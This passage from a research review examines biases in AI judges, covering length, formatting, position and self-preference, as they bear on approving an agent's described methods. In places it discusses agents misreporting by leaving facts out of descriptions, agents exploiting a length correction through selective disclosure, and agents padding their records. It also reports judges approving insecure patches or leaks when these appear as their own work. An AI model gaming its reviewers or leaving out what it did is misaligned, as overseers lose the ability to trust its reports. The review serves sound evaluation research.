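| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 100% | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 96% | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 100% | +0.68 |

Soumik concludes that verbosity bias depends on the model and that Claude prefers shorter answers, but the evidence for Claude's preference is weak. With 50 pairs and no ties, Claude's score of −0.12 has a 95% confidence interval of about −0.40 to +0.16. The interval would exclude zero only if Claude had called about four in five pairs a tie. Chance is unlikely to explain the high scores for Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

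A judge that always picked the longer answer would score 100% on the truncated answers, so high accuracy there doesn't show that a judge recognized the missing content. Such a judge would also score +1.00 on the expansion pairs. No judge came close to that, so length alone did not determine their choices.

The expansion pairs are also flawed, because in 16 of the 50 the supposed expansion was shorter than the original. An earlier version of Soumik's analysis confused an answer's length with its place in the pair, which inflated the verbosity scores. The corrected score uses the answer that was actually longer, but in those 16 pairs that is the original, so preferring it doesn't show a preference for padding. Evaluators who generate padding with a model should count the words in every version before using it.

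Asking the judges to reason step by step did not remove the preference for length. GPT-4o's score rose from −0.04 to +0.26 and Claude's from −0.12 to +0.06, while the other three judges' scores stayed the same or rose slightly. All five judges date from 2024 or 2025, so these figures don't indicate how large the bias is in current models.

In Soumik's truncation pairs, the fuller answer is always better, but in the disclosure test a fuller description can deserve rejection because of what it reveals. A judge could score 100% on the truncation pairs and still approve the description that mentions the payment tests just because it is thorough.

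### Formatting can look like length

Soumik describes style bias as far larger than verbosity bias for every model. The published scores support this for three judges, but not for GPT-4o, which had little of either bias, or Llama, whose preference for Markdown (+0.40) was slightly weaker than its preference for length (+0.44).

The judges' preference for Markdown might be reasonable if headings and bullets made the answers easier to use. To check, Soumik and a volunteer each chose between the two formats on 30 pairs. They preferred Markdown 57% of the time on average, compared with 73–97% for every judge except GPT-4o. They agreed on only 53% of the pairs, so the human preference is uncertain, but it was clearly weaker than that of most judges.

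The effect also depended on the subject. Claude and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the Markdown version of every mathematics answer, whichever version came first, but Claude had no overall preference in creative writing. Descriptions of an agent's method are technical, so formatting may affect how they are judged more than the averages suggest. Step-by-step reasoning lowered Claude's preference for Markdown from +0.68 to +0.49.

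An evaluator must keep the layout fixed when testing length. If the unpadded description is two sentences and the padded one is a bulleted list with a heading, any change in approval could come from the formatting. Converting every description to plain sentences before judging removes this difference.

### Matching the lengths

Another approach is to make all the texts about the same length. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) did this with summaries of 200 science articles from the *Guardian*. Four models summarized each article, and four judging setups compared the summaries in pairs. One of these setups used a model that had also written summaries.

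In the first drafts, the longer summary won about 74% of the pairs in which the judge chose a winner. The winning summary was 13–14 words longer on average. The researchers then required each summary to be about 10% as long as its article. A program counted the words and sent the model the difference from the target, and the model revised the summary until it was within 10% of the target length. The model reached the limit of 100 attempts for only four of the 800 summaries.

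After this, the longer summary won about 57% of decided pairs, and the average length gap between winner and loser shrank to about one word. The correlation between the length gap and the verdict fell from 0.25 to 0.16. Zarei and colleagues conclude that the remaining preferences reflect content more than verbosity, although the order of the two summaries still affected many verdicts.

Verbosity bias may not explain all of the fall from 74% to 57%. A longer summary can include more of the article, and the revisions may have removed facts as well as filler. Length also varied by model. GPT-OSS-120b met the length target in 60% of its first drafts and GLM-4.5-Air in only 7%, so some of the original preference for long summaries may have been a preference for particular models' work. The study has no human preferences to show which summaries were better.

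When a judge is assessing disclosure, a word limit can itself cause an omission. A limit of 25 words would leave room for the plain description of the 40 tests but not for the sentence about payments. The evaluator should first list the material facts, then set a limit that fits them all. In an experiment, padding the shorter description is safer than cutting the longer one.

### Removing length from the score

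A statistical correction adjusts the results without changing the texts. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) presents one for AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a judge compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline model. Developers could raise a model's win rate, the average probability that the judge prefers its answer, by making the model wordier.

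Dubois and colleagues estimated what the win rate would be if both answers had the same length. They fitted a logistic regression, which converts a sum of influences into a probability:

P(win) = logistic(model + length + instruction)

The model term represents the overall difference in quality between the two models. The instruction term allows for differences in how hard each instruction is. The length term is

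φ × tanh(difference in length / its standard deviation)

where φ is the strength of the length effect and the tanh function makes each further increase in length matter less. After fitting the regression, the researchers set the length term to zero and recalculated the win rate.

If the model term is 0.4, the length term is 0.8 and the instruction term is 0, the predicted chance of winning is logistic(1.2), or 77%. Without the length term, it is logistic(0.4), or 60%.

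The correction greatly reduced the reward for wordiness. When the researchers told a GPT-4 model to be concise or to give as much detail as possible, its win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3% before the correction and from 41.9% to 51.6% after it. The benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on people's votes, rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though with 38 models the rise could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

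The method works if length is a nuisance. When longer descriptions also contain more material facts, the length term absorbs some of the effect of those facts, and setting it to zero removes that effect from the score. To prevent this, an evaluator can include the facts in the regression:

P(approve) = logistic(a + bL + cF)

Here L is 1 if the description has 12 extra words, F is 1 if it mentions the payment tests, and a sets the approval rate for the plain version. If the longer descriptions are always the ones that mention the tests, L and F are equal, and we can estimate only the sum b + c. The padded version has L = 1 and F = 0, so including it lets us estimate b and c separately.

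With the earlier approval rates of 70%, 76% and 50%, b is about 0.31 and c is about −1.15. The positive b means that the judge slightly favors length. An evaluator who had only the plain and fuller descriptions would get the sum of b and c, −0.85, and might wrongly conclude that the judge penalizes length.

Dubois and colleagues also limited the size of the length term in their regression to make one form of cheating harder. A developer could cut short the answers on which a model did badly, so that the regression would attribute the losses to length and the correction would restore the score. An agent could distort a length correction in a similar way through selective disclosure, by being brief only about its worst methods.

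### Noticing what a description leaves out

A judge that reads only the eight words of the version with a fact removed has no information about the move, so even a reasonable verdict can be a false approval.

Testing a judge only on faulty runs can hide this limitation. *trajectory-judge* inserted faults, such as issuing a refund without the required eligibility check, into correct runs of a simulated customer-support agent. Four of the six types of fault left the agent's final reply unchanged. A judge that read only the customer's request and the reply flagged 34–76% of these faults, depending on the type, but it flagged the matching correct runs just as often, so its flags did not distinguish faulty runs from correct ones.

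Comparing each altered version with its own original avoids this mistake. When the same model read the whole record and checked each step, it flagged all of these faults and none of the 100 correct runs. It was much worse at checking the reply. The researcher added four invented promises to replies, and the model always caught one of them but caught the other three only once in 42 cases.

A judge with access to the full source can still miss what a description omits. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, gave judges the transcript of a medical consultation and a clinical note about it. Each flawed note differed from a clean version by a single error. Across eight judge designs, judges scored the flawed note below the clean one in 79–94% of pairs when the error was an added or altered statement, but in only 50–63% when it was a missing fact, compared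 with 50% expected by chance.

Rewording the instructions or combining several votes did not make the judges useful at finding omissions. Fox and colleagues got better results by having the judge list the facts in the transcript and then check whether the note contained each one. When the judge did this in a single call, it still detected only 36.9% of the notes with omissions, and it raised false alarms on 6.2% of clean notes. Checking each fact separately detected 24.6%, with 2.7% false alarms.

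For the test suite, a judge could first list the changes in the record and their consequences, then check the agent's description against the list. This is more specific than asking whether anything is missing. *AbsenceBench* (2025), which tests models on finding deleted text, found that they did substantially better when a placeholder marked each deletion. A description template with a field for "checks that run less often" might have a similar effect, because an agent that omits the information would leave a visible blank.

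The evaluator must also check that a removed fact is gone from the whole text. When Fox and colleagues tried to remove every trace of a fact from a note, 44% of attempts failed their checks, mostly because the fact remained elsewhere in the note or the note no longer read naturally. An agent's description could likewise omit the weekly schedule but still mention a file called "weekly-tests".

### Longer records of agent behavior

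Evidence about the length of agents' records is less consistent. In *Aligning Agents via Planning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had judges choose between two records of tool-using agents. When the tools were no help, judges often rejected a direct answer in favor of unnecessary tool calls. The researchers call this "effort bias" and warn that agents could exploit it by padding their records, but they don't report a rate.

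By contrast, *TrajBias* (He, 2026) reports that record length had no effect on the scores that seven judges, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave coding agents. Its summary of the findings does not give the size of the length effect or its margin of error. The result may differ from that of Wang and colleagues because of the task, since unnecessary tool calls can look like diligence in a way that extra length alone does not. In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Contest-Style Human-AI Co-Creation* (2026), the size of a code revision also predicted neither how much judges thought it had improved the program nor whether the program passed.

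He found a much stronger effect when an agent made an error and then recovered from it. Judges gave these records lower scores, with a Cliff's delta of up to 0.85. This measure is the chance that a score from one group exceeds a score from the other, minus the chance of the reverse, so 0.85 is close to complete separation. Records that show errors and recoveries are often longer, so a penalty for the errors could be mistaken for a penalty for length.

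A judge can also become less accurate on long records without preferring either short or long ones. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, accuracy was fairly stable below 4,000 tokens (word fragments) but fell sharply above 32,000, where several judges did worse than chance. Pairwise judges declined most steeply, probably because they had to read two full records at once. However, *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) tested four judges on six datasets of long texts and found a general decline with length on only three of the datasets.

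*BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) proposes a direct measure of length preference in judging agents. The evaluator adds repeated steps to the end of a correct record, shows the judge both versions and counts how often it picks the longer one. The paper reports results only for written answers, and from one small judge model, Qwen2.5-7B. The model picked answers padded with repeated sentences in 3 of 40 judgments (7.5%) in English and 10 of 40 (25%) in Hindi. Each set of 40 judgments was based on ten original answers.

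Repeating a step to lengthen an agent's record can also change how the agent should be judged. Running the same test twice can be a sensible check for unreliable results, and repeating an expensive job can waste the principal's money. Repeating a command that only lists files is safer, provided it changes nothing at that point in the record. The evaluator can then make a second version that replaces the repeated command with a material action of about the same length, such as moving the payment tests, and compare the judge's verdicts on the two versions.

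## Testing for the effect of order

When a judge compares two versions of a record, one of them has to come first. Position bias is a tendency to favor a text or an option because of where it appears. In an approval check, it can arise in several places:

- **Two methods side by side.** The judge might favor the agent that moved the 40 tests over one that ran them all in parallel on rented machines because it read about the move first.
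- **The list of verdicts.** "Answer APPROVE or REJECT" puts approval first.
- **Benefits and costs.** A description can open with the eight-minute result or with the tests that no longer run every night.

Judging each method alone removes only the order of the methods. The judge still reads the possible verdicts, and the details of the description, in some order.

### The swap test

The evaluator tests a pairwise judge by showing it each pair twice, with the order of the methods reversed the second time. In this example, method X is the move to a weekly run and method Y is the rented machines. The table shows a possible result for 100 pairs, with one example of each outcome.

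| Outcome | Verdict with X first | Verdict with Y first | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same winner | X | X | 60 |
| Same slot | X | Y | 20 |
| Tie once | Tie | Y | 12 |
| Tie twice | Tie | Tie | 8 |

In the second row, the judge picked whichever method came first. Zarei and colleagues define a separate rate for each way of counting these outcomes:

- The strict reversal rate counts only pairs that went to the same slot twice, here 20%.
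- The total disagreement rate adds the pairs with one tie, which makes 32%.
- The same-winner rate is 60%, and the rate of ties in both orders is 8%.
- Overall consistency combines those last two, for 68%.

An evaluator could therefore report a flip rate of 20% or 32% from the same verdicts. The rate also depends on whether the judge may call a tie, because a judge that has to choose may pick by position when it detects no difference.

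### Why two common measures disagree

Some studies report the flip rate, and others report the net lean, which is how far the first slot's share of wins departs from 50%. The same judge can look biased on one measure and unbiased on the other.

A judge can have no net lean toward either slot and still change its verdict when the order is swapped. For example, a judge that must pick a winner might read 100 pairs in both orders and pick the first slot both times for 15 pairs, the second slot both times for another 15, and the same method both times for the remaining 70. The first slot wins 30 readings from the first group and 70 from the last, which is 100 of the 200 readings, so the net lean is zero. The flip rate is 30% because the winning method changed with the order in 30 of the 100 pairs.

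If f is the share of pairs that go to the first slot both times and s is the share that go to the second, then

net lean = (f − s) / 2

flip rate = f + s

If all 30 flips had favored the first slot, that slot would have won 65% of the readings, a net lean of 15 percentage points, but the flip rate would still have been 30%.

The net lean is useful for comparing two agents over hundreds of tasks in random order, because flips in opposite directions largely cancel out. An approval check gives a verdict on each method, so a flip toward the first slot in one case doesn't correct a flip toward the second in another. For approval checks, the flip rate is more relevant, together with the noise floor.

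*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) reports both measures for 17 judges on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers that people have compared. Kimi K2.5 had a net lean of only 0.4 percentage points but changed 9.5% of its verdicts when the answers swapped places. Minimax M2.7 had a net lean of 2 points and a flip rate of 18.1%. Random variation probably explains part of both flip rates, since single runs matched the judge's own majority verdict only about 96% of the time for Kimi and 94% for Minimax.

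Some published leans are harder to interpret. Under the formulas above, a lean cannot exceed half the flip rate, but Qwen 3 8B had a lean of 19.2 points and a flip rate of 18.9%. Ties may explain this, because MT-Bench judges could call them. If a judge called 20% of pairs a tie in both orders and was consistent on the rest, the first slot would win 40% of all readings. Measured against 50%, that would look like a 10-point lean, even though order had no effect.

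The flip rate alone still supports Norman and colleagues' main conclusion about Qwen, that a judge can give nearly identical verdicts on repeated runs and still be strongly biased by position. Qwen's reliability across repeated runs was 0.992, where 1 means identical verdicts every time.

### Why some studies find almost no position bias

Soumik calls position bias negligible in all five judges tested, with scores of 0.04 or less. The score is the share of verdicts for the first answer minus the share for the second, on 50 pairs of identical answers. Judges could call a tie, so one that did so whenever the answers were identical would score zero, even if order strongly affected its choice between different answers. Verdicts for the first answer in some pairs would also cancel out verdicts for the second in others.

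The same study contains evidence that order did matter when the two answers differed. Soumik also ran the judges on 400 MT-Bench pairs in both orders and recorded a tie whenever the two verdicts disagreed. Claude Sonnet 4 had ties on 32.8% of pairs. Some of these were ties in both orders, but Soumik attributes the high rate to verdicts that changed with the order and calls this "position sensitivity", as distinct from position bias.

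*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports a similar contrast. GPT-4.1-mini usually preferred the first answer on 17 of 29 questions, a split that could easily be due to chance. But 24 of the questions individually showed a statistically significant position effect.

Early work avoided some of this confusion by keeping the figures separate. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) reported how often each judge was consistent, how often it favored the first answer and how often it favored the second. Most of the judges it tested favored the first.

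### Close cases and the study by Shi and colleagues

Difficulty accounts for much of the remaining difference between studies. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in a paper that shares the title *Judging the Judges* with Soumik's, examined the question using 15 judges from the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama families and more than 150,000 evaluations. The judges compared answers from about 40 sources on 22 tasks from MT-Bench and the software benchmark DevBench.

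The researchers used three metrics:

- **Repetition stability** is the average share of repeated readings that gave the most common verdict. It measures random variation, and a value of 1 means the judge never changed its verdict on identical input.
- **Position consistency** is the share of pairs with the same winner, or a tie, in both orders.
- **Preference fairness** gives the direction of the inconsistent verdicts, from −1 if every pair goes to the first slot to 1 if every pair goes to the second.

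To calculate preference fairness, the researchers count the inconsistent pairs that favored the first slot (p) and the second slot (r). A pair with one tie counts toward the slot that won the other reading. They multiply each count by its share of all inconsistent pairs and subtract:

r × r/(r + p) − p × p/(r + p) = r − p

The preference fairness score is then rescaled to run from −1 to 1. Its formula reduces to the difference between the two counts, so it is another measure of net lean. The judge with 15 flips each way would score 0, or perfectly fair, and only its position consistency of 70% would show that order affects its verdicts.

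Shi and colleagues conclude that chance does not explain the position bias of capable judges. The direction of the bias often changed between tasks, even for the same judge. The bias depended little on the length of the answers but heavily on the difference in their quality, and judges were most prone to it when the answers were close in quality. They were also more prone to it on cases where they disagreed with one another.

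Part of the link with quality comes from how the researchers measured quality. They estimated the quality gap from the judges' own verdicts and counted each inconsistent pair as a tie. If a judge reversed every verdict on two sets of answers when their order was swapped, each set would have a win rate of 50%, and the estimated gap would be zero even if one set was much better.

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, avoided this problem by controlling how similar the answers were. For each of 650 questions, they collected six answers from models of very different ability and another six from a single model. They had judges compare every pair within each set in both orders. Verdicts were inconsistent about three times as often on the single-model answers, and even GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were inconsistent on nearly a quarter of those pairs.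 These rates include random variation as well as position bias, but they support the finding that position bias affects close cases most.

Order, like wording, matters most for borderline methods. A swap test that uses only clear cases, such as deleting the 40 tests versus running them all in parallel, will probably underestimate the flip rate.

### Results from late 2026

Order can still strongly affect newer judges. Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMAdBench*, asked eight judges to compare pairs of chatbot answers that contained advertisements. The answers in each pair had the same content and the same advertisement, and differed almost only in where the advertisement appeared. The judges answered six questions about each pair, such as which answer read more naturally and which they preferred overall, and could call a tie.

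The swap error is the share of comparisons in which swapping the order of the answers changed which one the judge preferred, including cases where the judge declared a tie in only one order. It averaged 31.4% across the eight judges and was 24.4% for the most stable judge. The average was lower when the advertisement was labelled as sponsored (28.9%) than when it had no label (33.9%).

In tests by Norman and colleagues, two of these judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, changed only about 2% of their verdicts on JudgeBench, a set of difficult questions where one answer is objectively correct, when the order of the answers changed. A judge's flip rate on one kind of case is therefore a poor guide to its rate on another. Neither set involves agents' methods, but a choice between two defensible ways to speed up a test suite may resemble the advertisements more than it resembles questions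 with one correct answer.

*BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) had three judges compare summaries of news articles in both orders. The table shows the pairs on which each judge's verdict changed. The last column is calculated from the published estimates of each judge's position bias and leaves out ties.

| Judge | First slot both times | Second slot both times | Other changes | Chance of picking the second of two equally good summaries |
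|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 | 794 | 113 | 99% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27 | 273 | 29 | 76% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 38 | 68 | 36 | 55% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 favored the second slot in all but one of its 795 same-slot verdicts. GPT-4o-mini also favored the second slot here, but in *The Coin Flip Judge?* it preferred the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. An evaluator therefore can't correct for position bias by looking up which slot a model favors.

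*BayesJudge* also explains why testing only one order can't distinguish a strong preference from a strong position bias. Its model uses log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of choosing X to the chance of choosing Y. If X is first, the log-odds are the judge's preference for X plus the advantage of the first slot. If X is second, they are the preference minus that advantage. The average of the log-odds from the two orders therefore gives the preference, and half their difference gives the advantage of the first slot.

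For example, a judge might choose X in 90% of readings when X is first and 60% when it is second. The log-odds are 2.20 and 0.41, which average 1.30. That average corresponds to a probability of about 79%, which is how often the judge would choose X if position had no effect.

### Order when the judge sees one method

A judge that reads one method at a time still chooses from a list of verdicts. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) had six open models score one text at a time from 1 to 5. They rotated the list of scores so that every score appeared equally often in every position. Without position bias, the models would have chosen each position 20% of the time.

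On a set of news summaries, Gemma 3 27B chose the last score in the list 31% of the time and the first 12%. GPT-OSS-20B favored the first score, choosing it 28% of the time and the last 17%. GPT-OSS-120B was close to even.

Four of the six models showed the strongest order bias when the list had two options rather than three, five or nine. With two options, Gemma 3 27B's average bias corresponds to a split of about 59% to 41% between the two positions. The options described levels of quality, so the effect might be larger or smaller for "approve" and "reject".

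Telling the judge to ignore the order of the options made almost no difference. Adding worked examples for both ends of the scale reduced the bias by about a third. Varying the order between readings and averaging the scores was more dependable, and a few random orders worked nearly as well as a perfectly balanced set.

When judges scored a text on several criteria at once, such as coherence and relevance, Xu and colleagues also changed the order of the criteria. Moving a criterion within the list changed its average score by up to 0.8 points on the five-point scale. The effect was statistically significant in 58 of 60 combinations of judge and criterion.

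This is the closest available evidence on whether the order of benefits and drawbacks affects a judge. None of the studies cited here varied that order in descriptions of agents' methods. An evaluator could test its effect by swapping the two sentences of the plain description, so that the eight-minute result comes before the move to a weekly run.

The sentences should stay separate, because joining them with "but" would emphasize whichever came second. The evaluator should also reorder only the description, not the record, because the order of events in the record is a fact about what the agent did. An agent that checked what the 40 tests covered before moving them acted differently from one that checked afterward.

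### The cost of calling disagreement a tie

A common remedy is to judge each pair in both orders and call the result a tie if the verdicts disagree. A judge that always picks whichever comes first would then produce only ties, so neither method would benefit from its position. The remedy doubles the number of judgments and leaves some cases undecided.

Its effect on accuracy depends on whether a tie can be the right answer. On MT-Bench, where people had called some pairs ties, it raised agreement with people by 0.7 to 4.7 points for all five of Soumik's judges. On LLMBar, a set of pairs in which one answer is clearly better but the other looks appealing, it lowered agreement by 1.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 11.1 points for GPT-4o.

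Soumik says that the remedy discards correct verdicts on such pairs, but some of those verdicts were correct only by luck. Suppose a judge picks the better method in both orders for 65 of 100 pairs, the worse method in both orders for 15, and the same slot in both orders for 20. If it read each pair once in a random order, it would be right about 75 times, because the better method would be in the favored slot for about half of those 20 pairs. The tie rule would discard those roughly ten lucky verdicts and keep the 65 correct ones that didn't depend on order.

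A better prompt can reduce the number of ties. When Soumik had Claude Sonnet 4 score each answer on several criteria and reason step by step before deciding, the share of ties fell from 32.8% to 12.5%. Forbidding ties would hide the judge's uncertainty from the evaluator without removing it. Zhang and colleagues prove that forced choices cannot reveal how often a judge considers two answers equal.

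When a judge compares two acceptable methods, a tie may do little harm, because either would satisfy the principal. An approval check, however, has to end in a yes or a no. Suppose a judge evaluates 200 methods with "approve" and "reject" listed in both orders, and 24 verdicts change with the order. If the principal would approve 16 of those 24, rejecting them all creates 16 false blocks, and approving them all creates 8 false approvals. Sending them to a person avoids both kinds of error if that person judges as the principal would, but that person has to review 12% of all cases, most of them probably borderline.

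The evaluator could instead have the judge assess each of these methods several times in each order and average the log-odds, as in the example of X and Y. The average gives a yes or a no unless it is exactly even, and it removes the effect of order if the two orders shift the log-odds by equal amounts in opposite directions. But 52% approval is barely more than even, so the evaluator needs a range around 50% within which a person decides.

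## Keeping the judge apart from the author

The model that judges a method is often the same model that chose it. A coding agent may review its own changes before submitting them, and asking it in the same conversation is cheap because the model has already processed everything there. Using the author as the judge can bias the verdict in three ways:

- **Self-preference** is a tendency to favor one's own text over the alternatives. If one model proposes moving the 40 tests and another proposes renting machines, the first model might pick its own proposal when it compares the two.
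- **Family preference** is a tendency to favor text from related models, such as a smaller model from the same company.
- **Self-attribution bias** is a tendency to judge an action more kindly when it appears as one's own. A judge might approve the move of the 40 tests when it looks like the judge's own earlier work, but reject the same move when a user describes it.

### One action in three places

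Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They kept the action fixed and changed where it appeared in the conversation:

- In the **baseline** condition, the action appeared in a user's message at the start of a new conversation.
- In the **same-turn** condition, the model produced the action and rated it within a single response.
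- In the **previous-turn** condition, the action appeared as the model's own earlier message, and the user then asked for a rating.

In the coding tasks, models fixed bugs in real software and rated their patches (sets of code changes) for correctness. They also wrote patches after reading planted comments containing requests for insecure code, then rated the risk or recommended whether to approve the patch. Other tasks involved using a computer, such as handling scam emails or company mail that contained confidential documents.

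For the bug fixes, the researchers ran each patch's tests to see whether it worked. They used the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well the ratings separated passing from failing patches. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen passing patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

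When GPT-5 rated its own patches, the AUROC was 0.99 in the baseline condition, 0.89 in the same-turn condition and 0.92 in the previous-turn condition. With 100 passing and 100 failing patches, the baseline ratings would put about 100 of the 10,000 passing-failing pairs in the wrong order, the same-turn ratings about 1,100 and the previous-turn ratings about 800.

The bias raised the ratings of failing patches more than those of passing ones. If the ratings follow the normal distributions assumed in signal detection theory, discriminability (d′) equals √2 × z(AUROC), so it fell from about 3.3 to 1.7 and 2.0.

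In one setting, self-attribution made a model five times as likely to approve an insecure patch. The researchers kept only patches that followed the planted instructions and contained a vulnerability, so each approval was a mistake. The ratio doesn't show how common these approvals were, since a rise from 1% to 5% and one from 15% to 75% are both fivefold.

Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in the baseline condition and 0 when the leak was presented as the model's own action. Large shifts in the opposite direction were five to ten times less common. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason did not consistently reduce the bias on insecure code.

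A related experiment suggests that a text's role in the conversation affects whether a model corrects errors in it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) put the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer. The "blind spot" is the relative drop in correct final answers when the error is in the model's own answer. If a model recovers from 80% of errors in the user's message and 28% of the same errors in its own answer, its blind spot is 1 − 28/80, or 65%. The average for 14 open models without built-in reasoning was 64.5%.

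Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models were often able to correct the error but didn't. Tsui traces this to training data that rarely show a model correcting itself. These models were continuing an answer rather than judging one, so the percentages don't apply to judges.

### Why fixed examples make self-review look better

Developers often test a judge on a fixed set of examples written by people or other models. Pasting each example into the conversation as if the judge had written it often fails to reproduce the bias. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches, the AUROC was 0.99 in both the same-turn and previous-turn formats. A developer who saw only this result would conclude that the format did no harm.

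That comparison changes the judge as well as the author, so differences between GPT-5 and Claude could explain part of the result. But when Khullar and colleagues had models rate one another's patches, the bias was again strongest for a model's own work. It sometimes persisted for other models' patches, and some models also underestimated the risk of computer actions that the researchers had written for them.

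Fixed examples can also lead a developer to choose the wrong threshold. Suppose failing patches in the test set get an average rating of 3 with a standard deviation of 1.5, and the developer rejects everything rated below 6. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the judge rejects about 98% of failing patches. If the same judge rates its own failing patches two points higher, it rejects only about 75% of them. The evaluator therefore has to test self-review on actions the model has just produced, and compare those verdicts with the model's verdicts on the same actions in a new conversation.

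Khullar and colleagues tested models that are now old, using simple tasks and short conversations. It is unknown how large the effect is in a current agent that has worked for hours.

### Telling the judge who wrote it

In experiments by Khullar and colleagues, explicitly telling a model who wrote a patch had little effect on the model's risk ratings. They showed models insecure patches in a new conversation and said that the model had written them, said that another model had, or didn't mention the author. Each model's average ratings typically differed by no more than half a point on a ten-point scale across these three conditions.

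Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* that authorship labels affect judges' scores. Ten models each chose 20 story elements from a list of 200, and the same models then judged the selections. All the wording came from the list, so a judge could not recognize an author's style. Calling a selection "your own" rather than the work of "another language model" raised its score by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale, whichever model had made it.

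The two results are similar relative to their scales. The shift Chae and colleagues found is about 7% of their scale's range, and the half-point shift in the other study is 5% of its range. In a second test by Chae and colleagues, the "own" label raised the overall scores of research proposals by only 0.2 points on a ten-point scale, and it lowered their feasibility scores. Such small shifts matter mainly for borderline cases, but an evaluator can avoid them by not telling the judge whether it wrote the work.

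### How uncertainty can look like self-preference

Early work linked self-preference to self-recognition. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found that GPT-4 could tell its own news summaries from those of people and two other models with 73.5% accuracy. After they trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognize their own summaries, the models that were better at recognizing them also favored them more.

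Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that much apparent self-preference comes from uncertainty. Suppose a judge has answered a hard question wrongly and must choose between its answer and a correct one. If it can't tell which is right, it may pick its own half the time. A study that counts these choices would report a strong preference for its own wrong answers, although the judge might be just as likely to pick anyone else's wrong answer.

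To separate the two, the researchers replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. They kept the correct answer and the judge the same, then calculated:

self-preference = P(vote for own wrong answer) − P(vote for another model's wrong answer)

The table shows some of the results. For the summaries, "wrong" means that a separate model, GPT-5, considered the summary inferior.

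| Judge | Task | Votes for its own wrong answer | Self-preference after the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | General knowledge | 35.5% | 0.3 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B | General knowledge | 62.0% | 19.3 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | General knowledge | 65.4% | 23.3 points |
| GPT-4 | News summaries | 49.2% | −17.8 points |

In 2024, GPT-4 was one of the models that seemed to favor their own summaries. With this correction, it was less likely to vote for its own inferior summary than for another model's, though the result comes from only 59 cases.

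Roytburg and colleagues repeated four earlier studies, with 37,448 comparisons in all. They attribute an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference to the judges' uncertainty, and about half of the results lost statistical significance.

The correction's effect varied widely between models. On one set of math problems, it reduced self-preference by an average of 98.8%. Seven of the 11 models had reductions above 100%, meaning they favored the other models' wrong answers. In the average, these offset Qwen2.5 72B, which still favored its own wrong answers by 20 points.

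This re-analysis applies to self-preference. It does not measure family preference separately, and if the replacement answer comes from a related model, the subtraction also removes any family preference. The re-analysis does not undermine the evidence for self-attribution bias, because Khullar and colleagues compared the same model's ratings of the same patch. Uncertainty might make a judge easier to sway, but it doesn't explain why ratings consistently improve when the patch appears as the judge's own.

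*Structural Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Piaget, Rosselet and Gaspoz, 2026) reports raw self-preference of up to 73.3 percentage points when models compared dictionary definitions without knowing who wrote them. Without a control like the one above, such a gap could reflect better definitions or the judge's uncertainty as well as bias.

### What uncertainty doesn't explain

Newer models still rank their own answers higher than other judges do. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from doctors, then had each model rank all eight answers without seeing which model wrote them. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other judges did. All eight models favored their own answers, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash.

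An undecided judge would tend to rank answers closer to the middle of the list, which is 4.5. That could explain the result for the two Qwen models, whose answers the other judges put near the bottom. It can't explain the result for GPT-5.6 Sol, because the published figures imply that this model ranked its own answers at 1.7 on average, while the other judges put them at 4.7. Revealing which model wrote each answer barely changed the average bias, which fell from 1.24 to 1.15 places on the questions where the researchers tried this.

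Sol may have had different standards from the other judges. If a model's standards favor a certain kind of answer, it will probably write such answers and rank them highly. The doctors' review was incomplete, so the rankings don't show whether Sol or the other judges were right.

A judge can also repeat its own mistakes on tasks with a definite right answer. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had judges read programs and predict which tests the programs would pass. On tests that the programs failed, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to predict a pass for its own programs as for an unrelated model's.

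GPT-5's failures may have been harder to spot because it was a stronger programmer. When Pombal and colleagues compared programs of similar difficulty, the ratio ranged from 7 to 15, except in the easiest group, where GPT-5 made no such mistakes on its own programs. One likely explanation is that a model that misunderstands a problem when writing a program misunderstands it the same way when judging the program. On separate instruction-following tasks, more reasoning did not reduce self-preference.

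### Judging a relative's work

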